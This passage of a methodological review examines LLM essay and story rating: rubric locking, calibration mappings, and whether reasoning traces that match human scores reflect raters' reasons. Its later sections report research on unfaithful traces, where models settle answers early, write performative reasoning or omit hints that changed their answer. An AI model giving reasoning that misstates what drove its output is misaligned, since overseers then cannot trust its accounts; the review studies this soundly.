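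The evidence that models reinterpret the rubric is weaker. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases in a chatbot benchmark. Much of this variation can come from the temperature setting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0, though GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Repeated runs also can't detect a reinterpretation that is the same every time. For example, a model might apply "some complexity" strictly to fantasy stories and leniently to family dramas in every run.

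Other results suggest that wording matters a great deal. In *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), rewriting the rubric raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on ASAP 2.0 from 18.2% to 46.7%. But 18.2% is very low. In the sample that Rangel and Davalos drew from the same collection, 37% of the essays have a score of 3, so a rater who always answered 3 would have been right about twice as often. The model was probably much too harsh or too lenient with the original rubric, and the new wording may have corrected that. If so, calibration could have produced some of the same gain.

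### How RULERS works

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, combine a fixed rubric with calibration. Their system works as follows on ASAP 2.0.

1. A model converts the human rubric once into four traits (position, evidence, organisation and language), with descriptions of the score levels for each, 20 checklist items, and rules about evidence.
2. The program stores this bundle with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Hong and colleagues call this locking. Every essay is then scored with exactly the same bundle.
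3. The scoring model marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear) and gives evidence for its decision. For a claim or a spelling error, the evidence is a quoted sentence. For the development of an argument, it is a passage from a paragraph.
4. The program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the place cited, and calculates a score for each trait.
5. A mapping fitted on up to 200 labelled essays converts the results to a score on the human scale.

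For trait k, the score is

s_k = Clamp(Round(1 + (S − 1)μ_k)),

where S is the highest possible score, μ_k is the average of the trait's checklist decisions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Clamp keeps the result between 1 and S. Suppose a trait has five items and the model marks them 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The total is 6 out of a possible 10, so μ_k is 0.6. On a six-point scale, the trait score is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

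A high score also requires evidence. If the model supplies fewer than m valid quotations for a trait, the program caps the score at τ − 1, where τ is the threshold for a high score. With m = 2 and τ = 4, the essay above would drop to a 3 if the model had invented one of the two quotations.

The mapping has two stages. Ridge regression first combines the trait scores and several other measurements into one continuous score, z. It is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which makes it less likely to overfit a small sample. Quantile matching then converts z to a human score:

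g(z) = F_human⁻¹(F_model(z)).

F_model(z) is the share of labelled essays whose z value is no higher than the given z. F_human⁻¹ gives the human score at the same position in the human distribution. Suppose there are ten labelled essays. The table lists their z values and human scores, with each row sorted separately.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
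| z | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A new essay with a z of 3.4 ranks at or above nine of the ten, and the ninth human score is 5, so it gets a 5. Rounding would have given it a 3. Quantile matching never reverses the order of two essays, so it will give a weak essay a 5 or 6 if the regression has put that essay near the top.

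Hong and colleagues work through a real essay in which a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a relief programme after the Second World War. The trait scores are 4, 4, 3 and 3, and average 3.5. The regression also takes as inputs the logarithm of the essay's length, the model's stated confidence, its uncertainty, and an indicator for ties. The final score is 4, the same as the human score.

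The locked bundle still depends on how the model that wrote it interpreted the rubric. The ASAP 2.0 rubric describes whole essays and has no separate trait scores, so the four traits are an interpretation. When GPT-4o converted the rubric three times, it always wrote 20 items, but the mix of evidence types varied, and one in three conversions typically contained an item with no basis in the original. Locking applies one of these versions to every essay but doesn't show that it is the best one. The items also contain words that need judgement. For example, to check whether an essay "states a clear position", the scoring model has to decide each time what counts as clear.

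The evidence check has a similar limit because it catches invented quotations but not real ones that don't support the decision or didn't influence it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that models' explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and can't replace human review. A quotation still lets a reviewer check a disputed score quickly.

### Results on essays and summaries

With GPT-4o-mini and 200 labelled essays, QWK on ASAP 2.0 is 0.46 when the model scores essays directly, 0.54 after those scores are calibrated, and 0.71 with RULERS. The paper's main table shows a larger gap, 0.43 for direct scoring and 0.73 for RULERS, but it compares RULERS with uncalibrated baselines, though the text describes a calibration step for one of them, which scores traits separately. The fair comparison is between calibrated direct scoring at 0.54 and RULERS at 0.71.

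The next table shows this comparison for all four datasets. SummHF contains summaries, DREsS contains essays by learners of English, and WebNLG contains short texts generated from structured data.

| Dataset | Calibrated direct scoring, 100 labels | RULERS, 100 labels | Calibrated direct scoring, 200 labels | RULERS, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DREsS | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
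| WebNLG | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SummHF | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

RULERS is clearly better on both sets of essays. On summaries, calibrated direct scoring does better with 100 labels and worse with 200, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so either difference could be due to chance. With 50 labels, direct scoring has a larger lead, 0.36 to 0.28, probably because its mapping has one input, while RULERS has to estimate the effects of several inputs and their combinations from the same few labels. RULERS uses about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, more than three times as many as direct scoring.

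Part of RULERS's advantage on ASAP 2.0 may come from essay length. Its regression uses length as an input, while the calibrated baselines use only their own final scores. Longer essays in this collection tend to have much higher human scores. Rangel and Davalos predicted scores from length alone, using a mapping fitted on 100 labelled essays, and reached a QWK of 0.688. RULERS reached 0.70 with the same number of labels, though on a different test sample. Rangel and Davalos's best single language model reached 0.538 after calibration, almost exactly the figure for calibrated direct scoring in the RULERS experiments. When they combined length with the average score of their three best models, QWK rose to 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human raters.

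In one of their examples, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. The formula raised it to a 4 because it was long, which brought it closer to the human score of 5. But the formula would also reward a student who padded a weak essay, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in consequential decisions. Hong and colleagues don't report results for RULERS without length or for direct scoring with length. Either result would show how much the checklist and evidence contribute on ASAP 2.0.

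This affects how to interpret the ablations, in which Hong and colleagues remove one component at a time. They use GPT-4o-mini and report QWK.

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Without rubric locking | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Without evidence checks | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Without calibration | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Calibration matters most on every dataset. Without it, RULERS does worse on ASAP 2.0 than uncalibrated direct scoring (0.26 against 0.43). The checklist's raw scores are therefore a poor match for the human scale, although they may contain useful information that the regression can extract. Locking adds between 0.02 and 0.04, which is a real gain on ASAP 2.0, with its 7,421 test essays, but smaller than the standard error on SummHF. These results support the claim about scale much more strongly than the claim about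 reinterpretation, particularly as all the models ran at temperature 0.

Newer models may need less correction. Rangel and Davalos also tested four proprietary models on 50 of the essays, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 without calibration. With so few essays, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.588 to 0.853.

### Reordered and paraphrased rubrics

If locking removes the effects of wording, RULERS should give similar results with different versions of the same rubric. Hong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, SummHF and DREsS. They used the standard rubric, a reversed version that lists the levels from lowest to highest, and a paraphrase. In the paraphrase, for example, "crystal clear and completely logical" became "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning".

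RULERS performed about as well with the reversed rubric as with the standard one on all three datasets, and it beat the baselines with every version of the rubric. Direct scoring and AutoScore, a method that extracts evidence before scoring, did much worse with the reversed rubric, especially on ASAP 2.0.

The result is good evidence that the whole system is stable, but it doesn't show that locking is the reason. Reversing the levels might make a model harsher without changing how it ranks the essays. That would lower QWK for an uncalibrated baseline, while a calibrated system could correct for the change if its mapping were refitted for each version. Calibrating the baselines separately for each rubric would show whether locking adds anything. The test also covers only one paraphrase per dataset, and all the versions are meant to have the same meaning, whereas a researcher who rewrites a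 codebook usually wants to change its meaning.

### Choosing a mapping

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with five-point scales. A version of quantile matching that updates after each labelled example ranked first overall and reduced the median absolute error by 31%. But quantile matching did worse than two other methods when Sunkavalli used 100 labelled essays on the 1,000-point scale. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 191 points without calibration, 178 with quantile matching, 160 after adding a constant to each model's scores, and 154 with a linear mapping.

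The scales probably explain much of this difference. With five possible scores, quantile matching has to estimate only a few boundaries, so 100 labels may be enough. The Brazilian essays have many more possible totals, so the mapping can fit noise in the sample. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends a simple linear correction at about 100 labels and a flexible method at 1,500. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 labels. A researcher with 100 labels and a fine-grained scale should therefore start with a linear mapping.

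The model's output also limits what calibration can do. In the experiment by Rangel and Davalos, calibrating the best single model with 100 essays lowered QWK from 0.575 to 0.538 and raised the share of essays at least two points away from the human score from 6.6% to 19.6%. If a model gives nearly every essay a 2, 3 or 4, a mapping can only relabel those three groups, and it can't separate the excellent essays from the good ones among the 4s. Moving all the 4s up to 5 would also give many ordinary essays a 5. Several trait scores, or the average of several models, give the mapping finer distinctions to work with, which is an advantage of the RULERS design.

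Calibration also leaves most disagreements about individual texts unresolved. Lyu and Thompson reduced every rater's average bias to almost nothing, but the best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the remaining variance is noise. In Subasic and colleagues' study, the median Kendall's tau was 0.450 both before and after calibration. This is nearly guaranteed when a mapping never reverses the order of two items, because only ties can change.

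A mapping applies only to the model, rubric and kind of text used to fit it. Replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered average scores on the Brazilian essays by 133 points under the same rubric, so locking the rubric doesn't keep scores stable when the model changes. Sunkavalli suggests rescoring a fixed set of essays after each update. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study with high probability.

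### Locking and calibrating a refined codebook

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking can preserve the faults of a vague or inconsistent rubric. For example, level 4 of the original codebook for story complexity allows "minor areas" that lack depth. A checklist based on it would either repeat that vague phrase or replace it with a model's interpretation, and the same wording would then be used to score every story. Requiring quotations creates another problem, because a short extract is poor evidence for a quality such as coherence, which depends on the whole text.

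A better codebook would therefore help RULERS, and the resulting scores would still benefit from calibration. Refinement can improve how a model ranks texts. In the engagement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it raised Kendall's tau, which a mapping of the original scores could hardly have done. The method in *SPLICE* optimises a rubric for rank correlation alone, so the scores can still be on the wrong scale. A mapping can correct the scale afterwards without changing the order.

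Refinement can also create errors of scale. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one rewritten rubric made the model too strict. If the new rubric still separates better answers from worse ones, calibration could correct some of this error. Calibration has to come last, because each change to the codebook may alter how strictly the model scores.

The full sequence would be to refine the codebook, have an expert check it, lock it, fit a calibration mapping on new labelled texts, and test the result on a further set. No published study appears to have tested this sequence. The most informative experiment would compare the original and refined codebooks, each with and without calibration. If refinement lowers MSE only when the scores are uncalibrated, it has mainly corrected the scale, and a mapping would have taken less work. If it still lowers MSE after calibration and also raises tau, the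 new wording has improved the model's judgement of the texts.

Such an experiment needs many labels. Writing a five-level rubric from matched traces takes at least 250, and RULERS uses up to 200 more for calibration. In HANNA, roughly 570 stories per criterion pass Zhang and colleagues' filter for disagreement, so about 120 would remain for the final test after both steps.

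## Whether a matching trace shows why people gave the rating

A codebook built from matched traces depends on the assumption that reasoning which reaches the human score resembles the raters' own. Neither calibration nor extra labels can check this. Zhang and colleagues describe testing the validity of traces as "beyond the scope" of their paper and ask only whether the traces make LLM raters more reliable. In their conclusion, however, they call the traces "high-fidelity proxies" for the reasoning of human judges.

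Sceptics think a matched trace may be a rationalisation. A model could give a story a 2 because it is short, but write a trace that lists plausible faults and never mentions length. If the raters also gave the story a 2, the procedure would keep that trace.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still differ from the raters' reasons. For example, a model might give a story a 2 because of its abrupt ending, and say so, while the raters gave it a 2 for its thin characters. An unfaithful trace could mention the thin characters by luck. So we need to check both whether traces reflect what drives the model's score and whether they contain the raters' reasons.

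### How much a match reveals

Even a rater who guesses at random will nearly always match the human score at least once in 16 runs. A match is therefore informative only if human-like reasoning leads to the human score more often than other reasoning does.

Suppose a share h of a model's runs use reasoning like the raters'. These runs match the human score with probability a, and the other runs match it with probability b. The share of matched traces with human-like reasoning is then

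ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

Suppose half of the runs use human-like reasoning (h = 0.5), and these runs match the human rating 60% of the time (a = 0.6) while the others match it 30% of the time (b = 0.3). Keeping only the runs that match raises the share with human-like reasoning from 50% to 67%. If only a tenth of the runs use human-like reasoning, the share rises from 10% to 18%, so most of the matching traces are still unlike the raters' reasoning. If a and b are equal, filtering doesn't change the share. Drawing 16 runs instead of one finds a match for more texts, but it doesn't make any single match better evidence of how the raters reasoned.

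Nobody has measured a and b for story ratings. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right answers come with wrong reasoning in mathematics, where a program can check each step. The study used small models trained on synthetic school problems. On problems like those in training, nearly all the correct answers had valid traces. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces, and more than half of those traces passed every check of format and arithmetic.

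For example, in one of their problems, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. To count a manatee's organs, a solver should add the glands to the ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea also gets 39, but its reasoning is wrong.

These models had 124 million parameters, so the 31.6% is weak evidence of how often a large model would make such errors. But it is easier to reach the right score by accident on a five-point rating scale than on the problems these models were given, which had 23 possible answers.

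### Texts that drop out

Suppose a dataset has 100 harder texts, on which each run has a 5% chance of matching the human score, and 100 easier texts, on which the chance is 40%. If a text is kept when at least one of 16 runs matches, nearly all of the easier texts are kept but only about 56 of the harder ones, so the harder texts' share falls from 50% to 36%. The codebook then draws mainly on texts for which the model already more often matches the human score.

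For the harder texts that stay in, the matched trace is also unusual, since runs like it happen one time in 20. It may contain an insight the model usually misses or it may be a lucky mistake, and the filter doesn't separate the two.

The effect is probably strongest at the ends of the scale, which the models in Rangel and Davalos's essay study tended to avoid. If a generator model avoids them too, its matching traces for the top level come disproportionately from essays whose strengths it recognises easily. Sampling the same number of traces at each level doesn't restore the texts missing within a level. Methods that revise a codebook from scoring errors have the opposite bias, because they concentrate on the texts that matching tends to exclude.

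Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well where models and people differ widely, and they suggest sampling a broader range of reasoning. They also propose inferring a separate trace for each rater instead of one for the combined score. A researcher can check for the problem without collecting more data by counting how many texts at each human score had no matching trace.

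### Explanations written to fit the score

For models that hide their reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' alternative is to give a model a score and have it explain that score. This amounts to deliberate rationalisation, and they call the results post hoc explanations. In another experiment they took the traces from GPT-4o, which has no native reasoning output. The table shows Kendall's tau, with MSE in brackets, for the three tasks that have results for every version.

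| Source of the codebook | Story engagement | Chatbot correctness | News summary consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.303 (2.044) | 0.354 (1.920) | 0.166 (2.861) |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.380 (1.525) | 0.370 (1.724) | 0.188 (2.591) |
| GPT-4o traces | 0.359 (1.956) | 0.379 (1.798) | 0.169 (2.904) |
| Post hoc explanations | 0.330 (1.743) | 0.376 (2.275) | 0.172 (2.533) |

On stories, refining the codebook from post hoc explanations raised tau about a third as much as refining it from native traces. On chatbot answers, tau was about the same with either, but post hoc explanations raised the MSE from 1.920 to 2.275, so the models ranked the answers slightly better while their scores moved further from the human ratings. Zhang and colleagues write that the post hoc codebook significantly outperforms the original "on both tasks", but they report three tasks and mark none of these results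 as statistically significant.

The comparison also changes more than the order of score and explanation, because only the post hoc explanations were checked to make sure another model could reach the score from them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) would call this a test of sufficiency, which means that the reasoning determines the answer. It distinguishes this from necessity, which means that the model uses the reasoning to reach its answer. Post hoc explanations can't pass a test of necessity, because the model had the score before it wrote them. They still improved tau, which suggests that some of the benefit of traces comes from useful descriptions of texts at each level, whether or not those descriptions produced the score.

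The GPT-4o results support this interpretation. Averaged over all eight tasks, its traces gave a tau of 0.339, compared with 0.316 for the original codebooks, 0.341 for gpt-oss-120b's traces and 0.361, the highest average, for DeepSeek-R1's. GPT-4o's traces raised tau on every task except story complexity, where it fell from 0.428 to 0.387. A model trained to reason at length is therefore not needed to raise average tau.

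Zhang and colleagues don't report a codebook built from unfiltered traces or from traces that ended on the wrong score. If either codebook worked as well as one built from matching traces, selecting for a match would add little, and the gain would come from the model's general knowledge of how to criticise a text.

They did test whether traces are useful for training. Fine-tuning a small rater on DeepSeek-R1's matched traces raised its average tau from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the scores alone gave 0.191. But traces can help without being sound. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the text of their training traces, the resulting models wrote no valid traces, yet they were about as accurate as a model trained on clean traces, with 60.1% correct on the hardest problems against 58.0%.

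### What drives a model's score

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied faithfulness in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the models that Zhang and colleagues use as generators. They wanted to know when each model settles on an answer and when its trace reveals that answer. They used three methods:

- A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the final answer at each point in the trace.
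- In forced answering, they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
- Another model read the trace so far and reported whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and forced answering could predict the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. The models were often confident almost immediately but kept producing text that read as if the answer were still undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the trace followed the model's internal state more closely. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. A score of 0 means they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227.

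*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. In the most common pattern, a model kept reasoning after it had settled on its answer. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task.

It isn't clear which kind of question a story rating resembles. Weighing a story's plot against its characters takes some thought, but a model might also form an impression in the first few lines and then justify it. Forced answering could test this on existing traces. A researcher would cut each matched trace at several points, ask the model for a score, and see when the score stops changing. Critiques after that point comment on a score the model has already settled on. Zhang and colleagues extract critiques from the whole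 trace, so they can't distinguish these from critiques that affected the score.

Traces can also omit what changed the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested this with a prompt whose example questions had a black square beside each correct option. The final question had a square beside an option that might be wrong. When DeepSeek's reasoning model switched to the marked option, it mentioned the square only 25% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without native reasoning. This difference is a reason to prefer native traces to GPT-4o's, even though the two led to codebooks of fairly similar quality.

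Written reasoning can still matter when it omits a cause of the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) finds that a trace's content influences the answer, although models seldom mention this. Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to ratings.

Some evidence comes from LLM raters themselves. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had models compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older extractive system. They kept the summaries fixed but changed the labels identifying each summary's source, sometimes swapping them or adding an uninformative badge. The labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations. Wordiness and a confident tone did too, even when the summaries were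 identical.

Stories in HANNA carry no such labels when a model rates them, but they vary in length and tone. If a generator model rates longer stories higher and its traces cite "depth" as the reason, the codebook will contain a rule about depth that came from a preference for length. Tapwal and colleagues reduced the influence of labels by having the model write notes with quotations for each criterion and lock them before scoring. The same order could be tried when generating traces for a codebook.

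### Model reasons and human reasons

The most direct evidence comes from datasets in which people recorded their reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer3, in which experts compare two AI responses and explain their preference. The researchers split each explanation into separate points and kept the cases with three to seven points. Each of 19 models then chose a response and listed its five main reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared in the list. Each reason could match only one point.

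Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points, though the maximum was below 100% because a model that gives five reasons can't cover seven points. Models that picked the human-preferred response about equally often still differed greatly in how many of the human points they recovered. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, recovered almost 50% fewer than o3.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. The models o3 and o3-mini also preferred B. The o3 model found three of the experts' four points. The o3-mini model found none of them, and praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters"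 without checking the length. A filter that only checks whether a model's verdict matches the experts' would keep both explanations.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a model with rewards only for correct verdicts. The share of human points it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on a separate set of creative writing. When they also rewarded human-like reasons, the shares rose to 37% and 25%. Matching doesn't change the generator model, so it need not cause the same decline. But the result shows that selecting for the human verdict can favour superficial reasons over human ones.

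*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) is a much smaller study that compares reasons for numerical scores. Seven models scored, on a scale from 0 to 6, 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. The study measured the cosine similarity between each model's rationale and that of one human rater. The table gives the averages, with the number of emails in brackets.

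| Model | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) | 0.37 (4) |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) | 0.39 (4) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) | 0.57 (2) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) | 0.52 (4) |

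In Hua and colleagues' data, six of the seven models gave rationales closer to the human's when the scores were one point apart than when they matched. Similarity was lower only when the scores were two points apart. This contradicts their conclusion that rationales were consistently more similar when the scores matched. The sample is tiny, and cosine similarity mostly reflects shared topics and vocabulary. Still, if the pattern holds in larger samples, the matching rule discards many traces that are as close to human reasoning as the ones it keeps.

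People who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted annotators' explanations into eight types. The annotators were judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When all four annotators chose the same label, the overlap in their types of reason was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other, where 1 would be complete overlap. When they split two against two, it was 0.56 and 0.60. So in the second dataset, agreement on the label was almost no guide to whether people had the same type of reason.

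Even one person can give the same label for different reasons. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked five annotators to judge a statement against a written caption and later against the photograph the caption described. They analysed 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Annotators kept both the label and the reason in 234 pairs of judgements, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. Some change was to be expected, because the photograph often added information.

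These results make it doubtful that a trace can recover "the" human reasoning behind a score. A HANNA score is the median of three people's ratings, and even two raters who both gave a story a 3 may have had different reasons. A matched trace could resemble one rater's reasoning, or neither's. The fair test is therefore to compare the trace with the reasons of a second rater who gave the same score, and see how closely each resembles the first rater's reasons.

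### Access to full reasoning

Researchers can study or mine a trace only if they can see it. When Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in 2025, OpenAI and Google showed users only a brief summary of the reasoning from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Full reasoning was available from the two generator models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, partly because they are open-weight, so anyone who runs them can read everything they generate. The provider of a proprietary model decides what customers see and can change that with any release.

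A summary may drop the specific remarks that become critiques, so it is a poor source for a codebook. Researchers limited to a proprietary model could instead ask it to reason in its visible answer before scoring, as the GPT-4o experiment suggests. On chatbot answers, this approach gave about the same tau as post hoc explanations and a much lower MSE, and it needs fewer model calls.

### Testing traces against raters' own reasons

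A first test could use HelpSteer3, which already contains experts' reasons, so it needs no new human data. A researcher could have a model judge each pair of responses 16 times, then compare the share of the expert's points that appear in traces that match the expert's rating with the share in traces that don't. If the shares are equal, matching gives no information about human reasons. However, matching is a weak filter when there are only two responses to choose from, because a model that guesses will match half the time.

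For ratings, someone would have to record raters' reasons as they score. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded 18 people thinking aloud while they solved problems, and two annotators marked which of 28 elements of reasoning appeared in each transcript. A similar study could have several people think aloud while rating each story, without seeing any model's output. Annotators who don't know the scores would then compare each rater's reasons with matched traces, unmatched traces and other raters' reasons.

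If matched traces shared more with a rater's reasons than unmatched traces did, the filter would be working as Zhang and colleagues hope. Matched traces could fairly be called good proxies if they shared as much with those reasons as the reasons of another rater who gave the same score. At the pace of the experts in the tutoring study, two people could explain their scores for 200 texts in about 19 hours of combined work, though stories would take longer to read.

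Such records are also limited, because thinking aloud may change how people rate, and people can rationalise too. A further comparison avoids this problem by testing the codebooks instead of the reasons. Researchers would build one codebook from the raters' recorded reasons, one from matched traces and one from unfiltered traces, then compare all three on new texts.

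## How much the refined codebooks improve agreement with people

A rewritten codebook is useful if it brings models' scores closer to human ones, even if the traces behind it don't reflect the raters' own reasons. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight rating tasks. The scores moved closer on average, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traces.

### Results on eight tasks

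The tasks come from five datasets. HANNA supplies ratings of stories for complexity and engagement. SummEval supplies expert ratings of machine-written news summaries for consistency (whether the facts are correct) and fluency. HelpSteer2 supplies ratings of chatbot answers for correctness and helpfulness. The other two supply overall scores for student essays and for Chinese-to-English translations.

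Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 rated held-out texts with the original codebook and with each refined one. Newer models have since superseded them all. The table shows the four models' average agreement with the human scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the original codebook.

| Task | Tau, original | Tau, DeepSeek-R1 traces | Tau, gpt-oss-120b traces | MSE, original | MSE, DeepSeek-R1 traces | MSE, gpt-oss-120b traces |
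|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.428 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 1.116 | 0.634* | 0.999 |
| Story engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.391* | 2.044 | 1.525 | 1.392 |
| Student essays | 0.421 | 0.491* | 0.459* | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| Summary consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.177 | 2.861 | 2.591 | 2.668 |
| Summary fluency | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.190 | 3.121 | 2.203 | 2.855 |
| Translation | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.356 | 2.392 | 1.942* | 1.953* |
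| Chatbot correctness | 0.354 | 0.370* | 0.378* | 1.920 | 1.724* | 1.804 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.366 | 0.390* | 0.376 | 1.801 | 1.642* | 1.585* |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.361 | 0.341 | 2.025 | 1.645 | 1.777 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.316 would mean that a model orders about 66% of pairs of texts as people do, and 0.361 would mean about 68%. The better set of codebooks would therefore match people's order on roughly two more pairs in every hundred. The drop in MSE is more noticeable, as its square root, a measure of the typical error, falls from 1.42 points to 1.28.

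The gain in tau is significant on only three of the eight tasks for each trace source, and the significant gains are not always the largest. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, a gain of 0.016 on chatbot correctness is significant but a gain of 0.084 on story complexity is not. Each test compares only four pairs of numbers, one pair per rater, so the average gain must be at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the four gains to be significant. All four raters must have gained about the same amount on chatbot correctness, while their gains on story complexity must have varied widely.

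These tests estimate whether another model would also benefit on the same texts, but they provide little evidence about whether the same four models would benefit on other texts. The consistency across tasks is better evidence that the refined codebooks help. Tau rose on all eight tasks with DeepSeek-R1 traces and on seven with gpt-oss-120b traces. If tau were equally likely to rise or fall on each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of it rising on all eight would be 1 in 256. The tasks are not fully independent, however, because three of the datasets supply two tasks each.

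The exception is story complexity, the paper's own example of a successful rewrite. Tau fell from 0.428 to 0.401 when the codebook was refined from gpt-oss-120b traces, and it also fell with GPT-4o traces. The DeepSeek-R1 codebook scored 0.111 higher than the gpt-oss-120b one, a larger difference than any refined codebook's gain over the original. DeepSeek-R1 may reason about complexity in a more useful way, or this codebook may have turned out well by luck. Zhang and colleagues tested only one codebook per task from each source, so their main results can't show which explanation is right.Eliciting that would require several codebooks, such as five written from different samples of the same model's traces. Until someone runs that test, researchers who use the method should compare the new codebook with the old one on scored texts before adopting it.

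Large models with refined codebooks agree with people better than the small models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on traces, whose average tau was 0.281. The large models already averaged 0.316 with the original codebooks, so most of this advantage comes from the models, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of how effective refinement is.

Newer raters may agree with people more often even before a codebook is refined. Han and Kim gave SummEval's original guidelines to five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and the models' averaged scores had an average tau of 0.501 with the experts. The original codebooks for the two SummEval tasks in the table gave 0.166 and 0.142. These figures are not directly comparable, because Han and Kim averaged scores across models, covered four qualities, and kept the summaries on which experts disagreed. Nobody knows whether a codebook that helped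 GPT-5 would help a model that already agrees with people much more often.

### New instructions or a new rubric

Zhang and colleagues tested on three tasks which part of the codebook matters. They used DeepSeek-R1 traces to replace only the task instructions, only the rubric, or both. The table shows tau, with MSE in brackets.

| Codebook | Story engagement | Chatbot correctness | Summary consistency |
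|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.303 (2.044) | 0.354 (1.920) | 0.166 (2.861) |
| New instructions | 0.372 (1.867) | 0.374 (1.827) | 0.168 (2.405) |
| New rubric | 0.380 (1.701) | 0.359 (1.836) | 0.185 (2.602) |
| Both | 0.380 (1.525) | 0.370 (1.724) | 0.188 (2.591) |

New instructions helped more on chatbot correctness, and a new rubric helped more on news summary consistency. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to gaps in the original codebooks. The chatbot codebook had a detailed rubric but no step-by-step procedure, while the news codebook had no detailed rating scale. The story codebook lacked both, and new instructions helped about as much as a new rubric.

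This explanation is sensible, but it came after the results, and the differences it explains are only 0.015 and 0.017 in tau. A stronger test would be to classify the other five codebooks by what they lack, predict which repair will help each one more, and then run the comparison.

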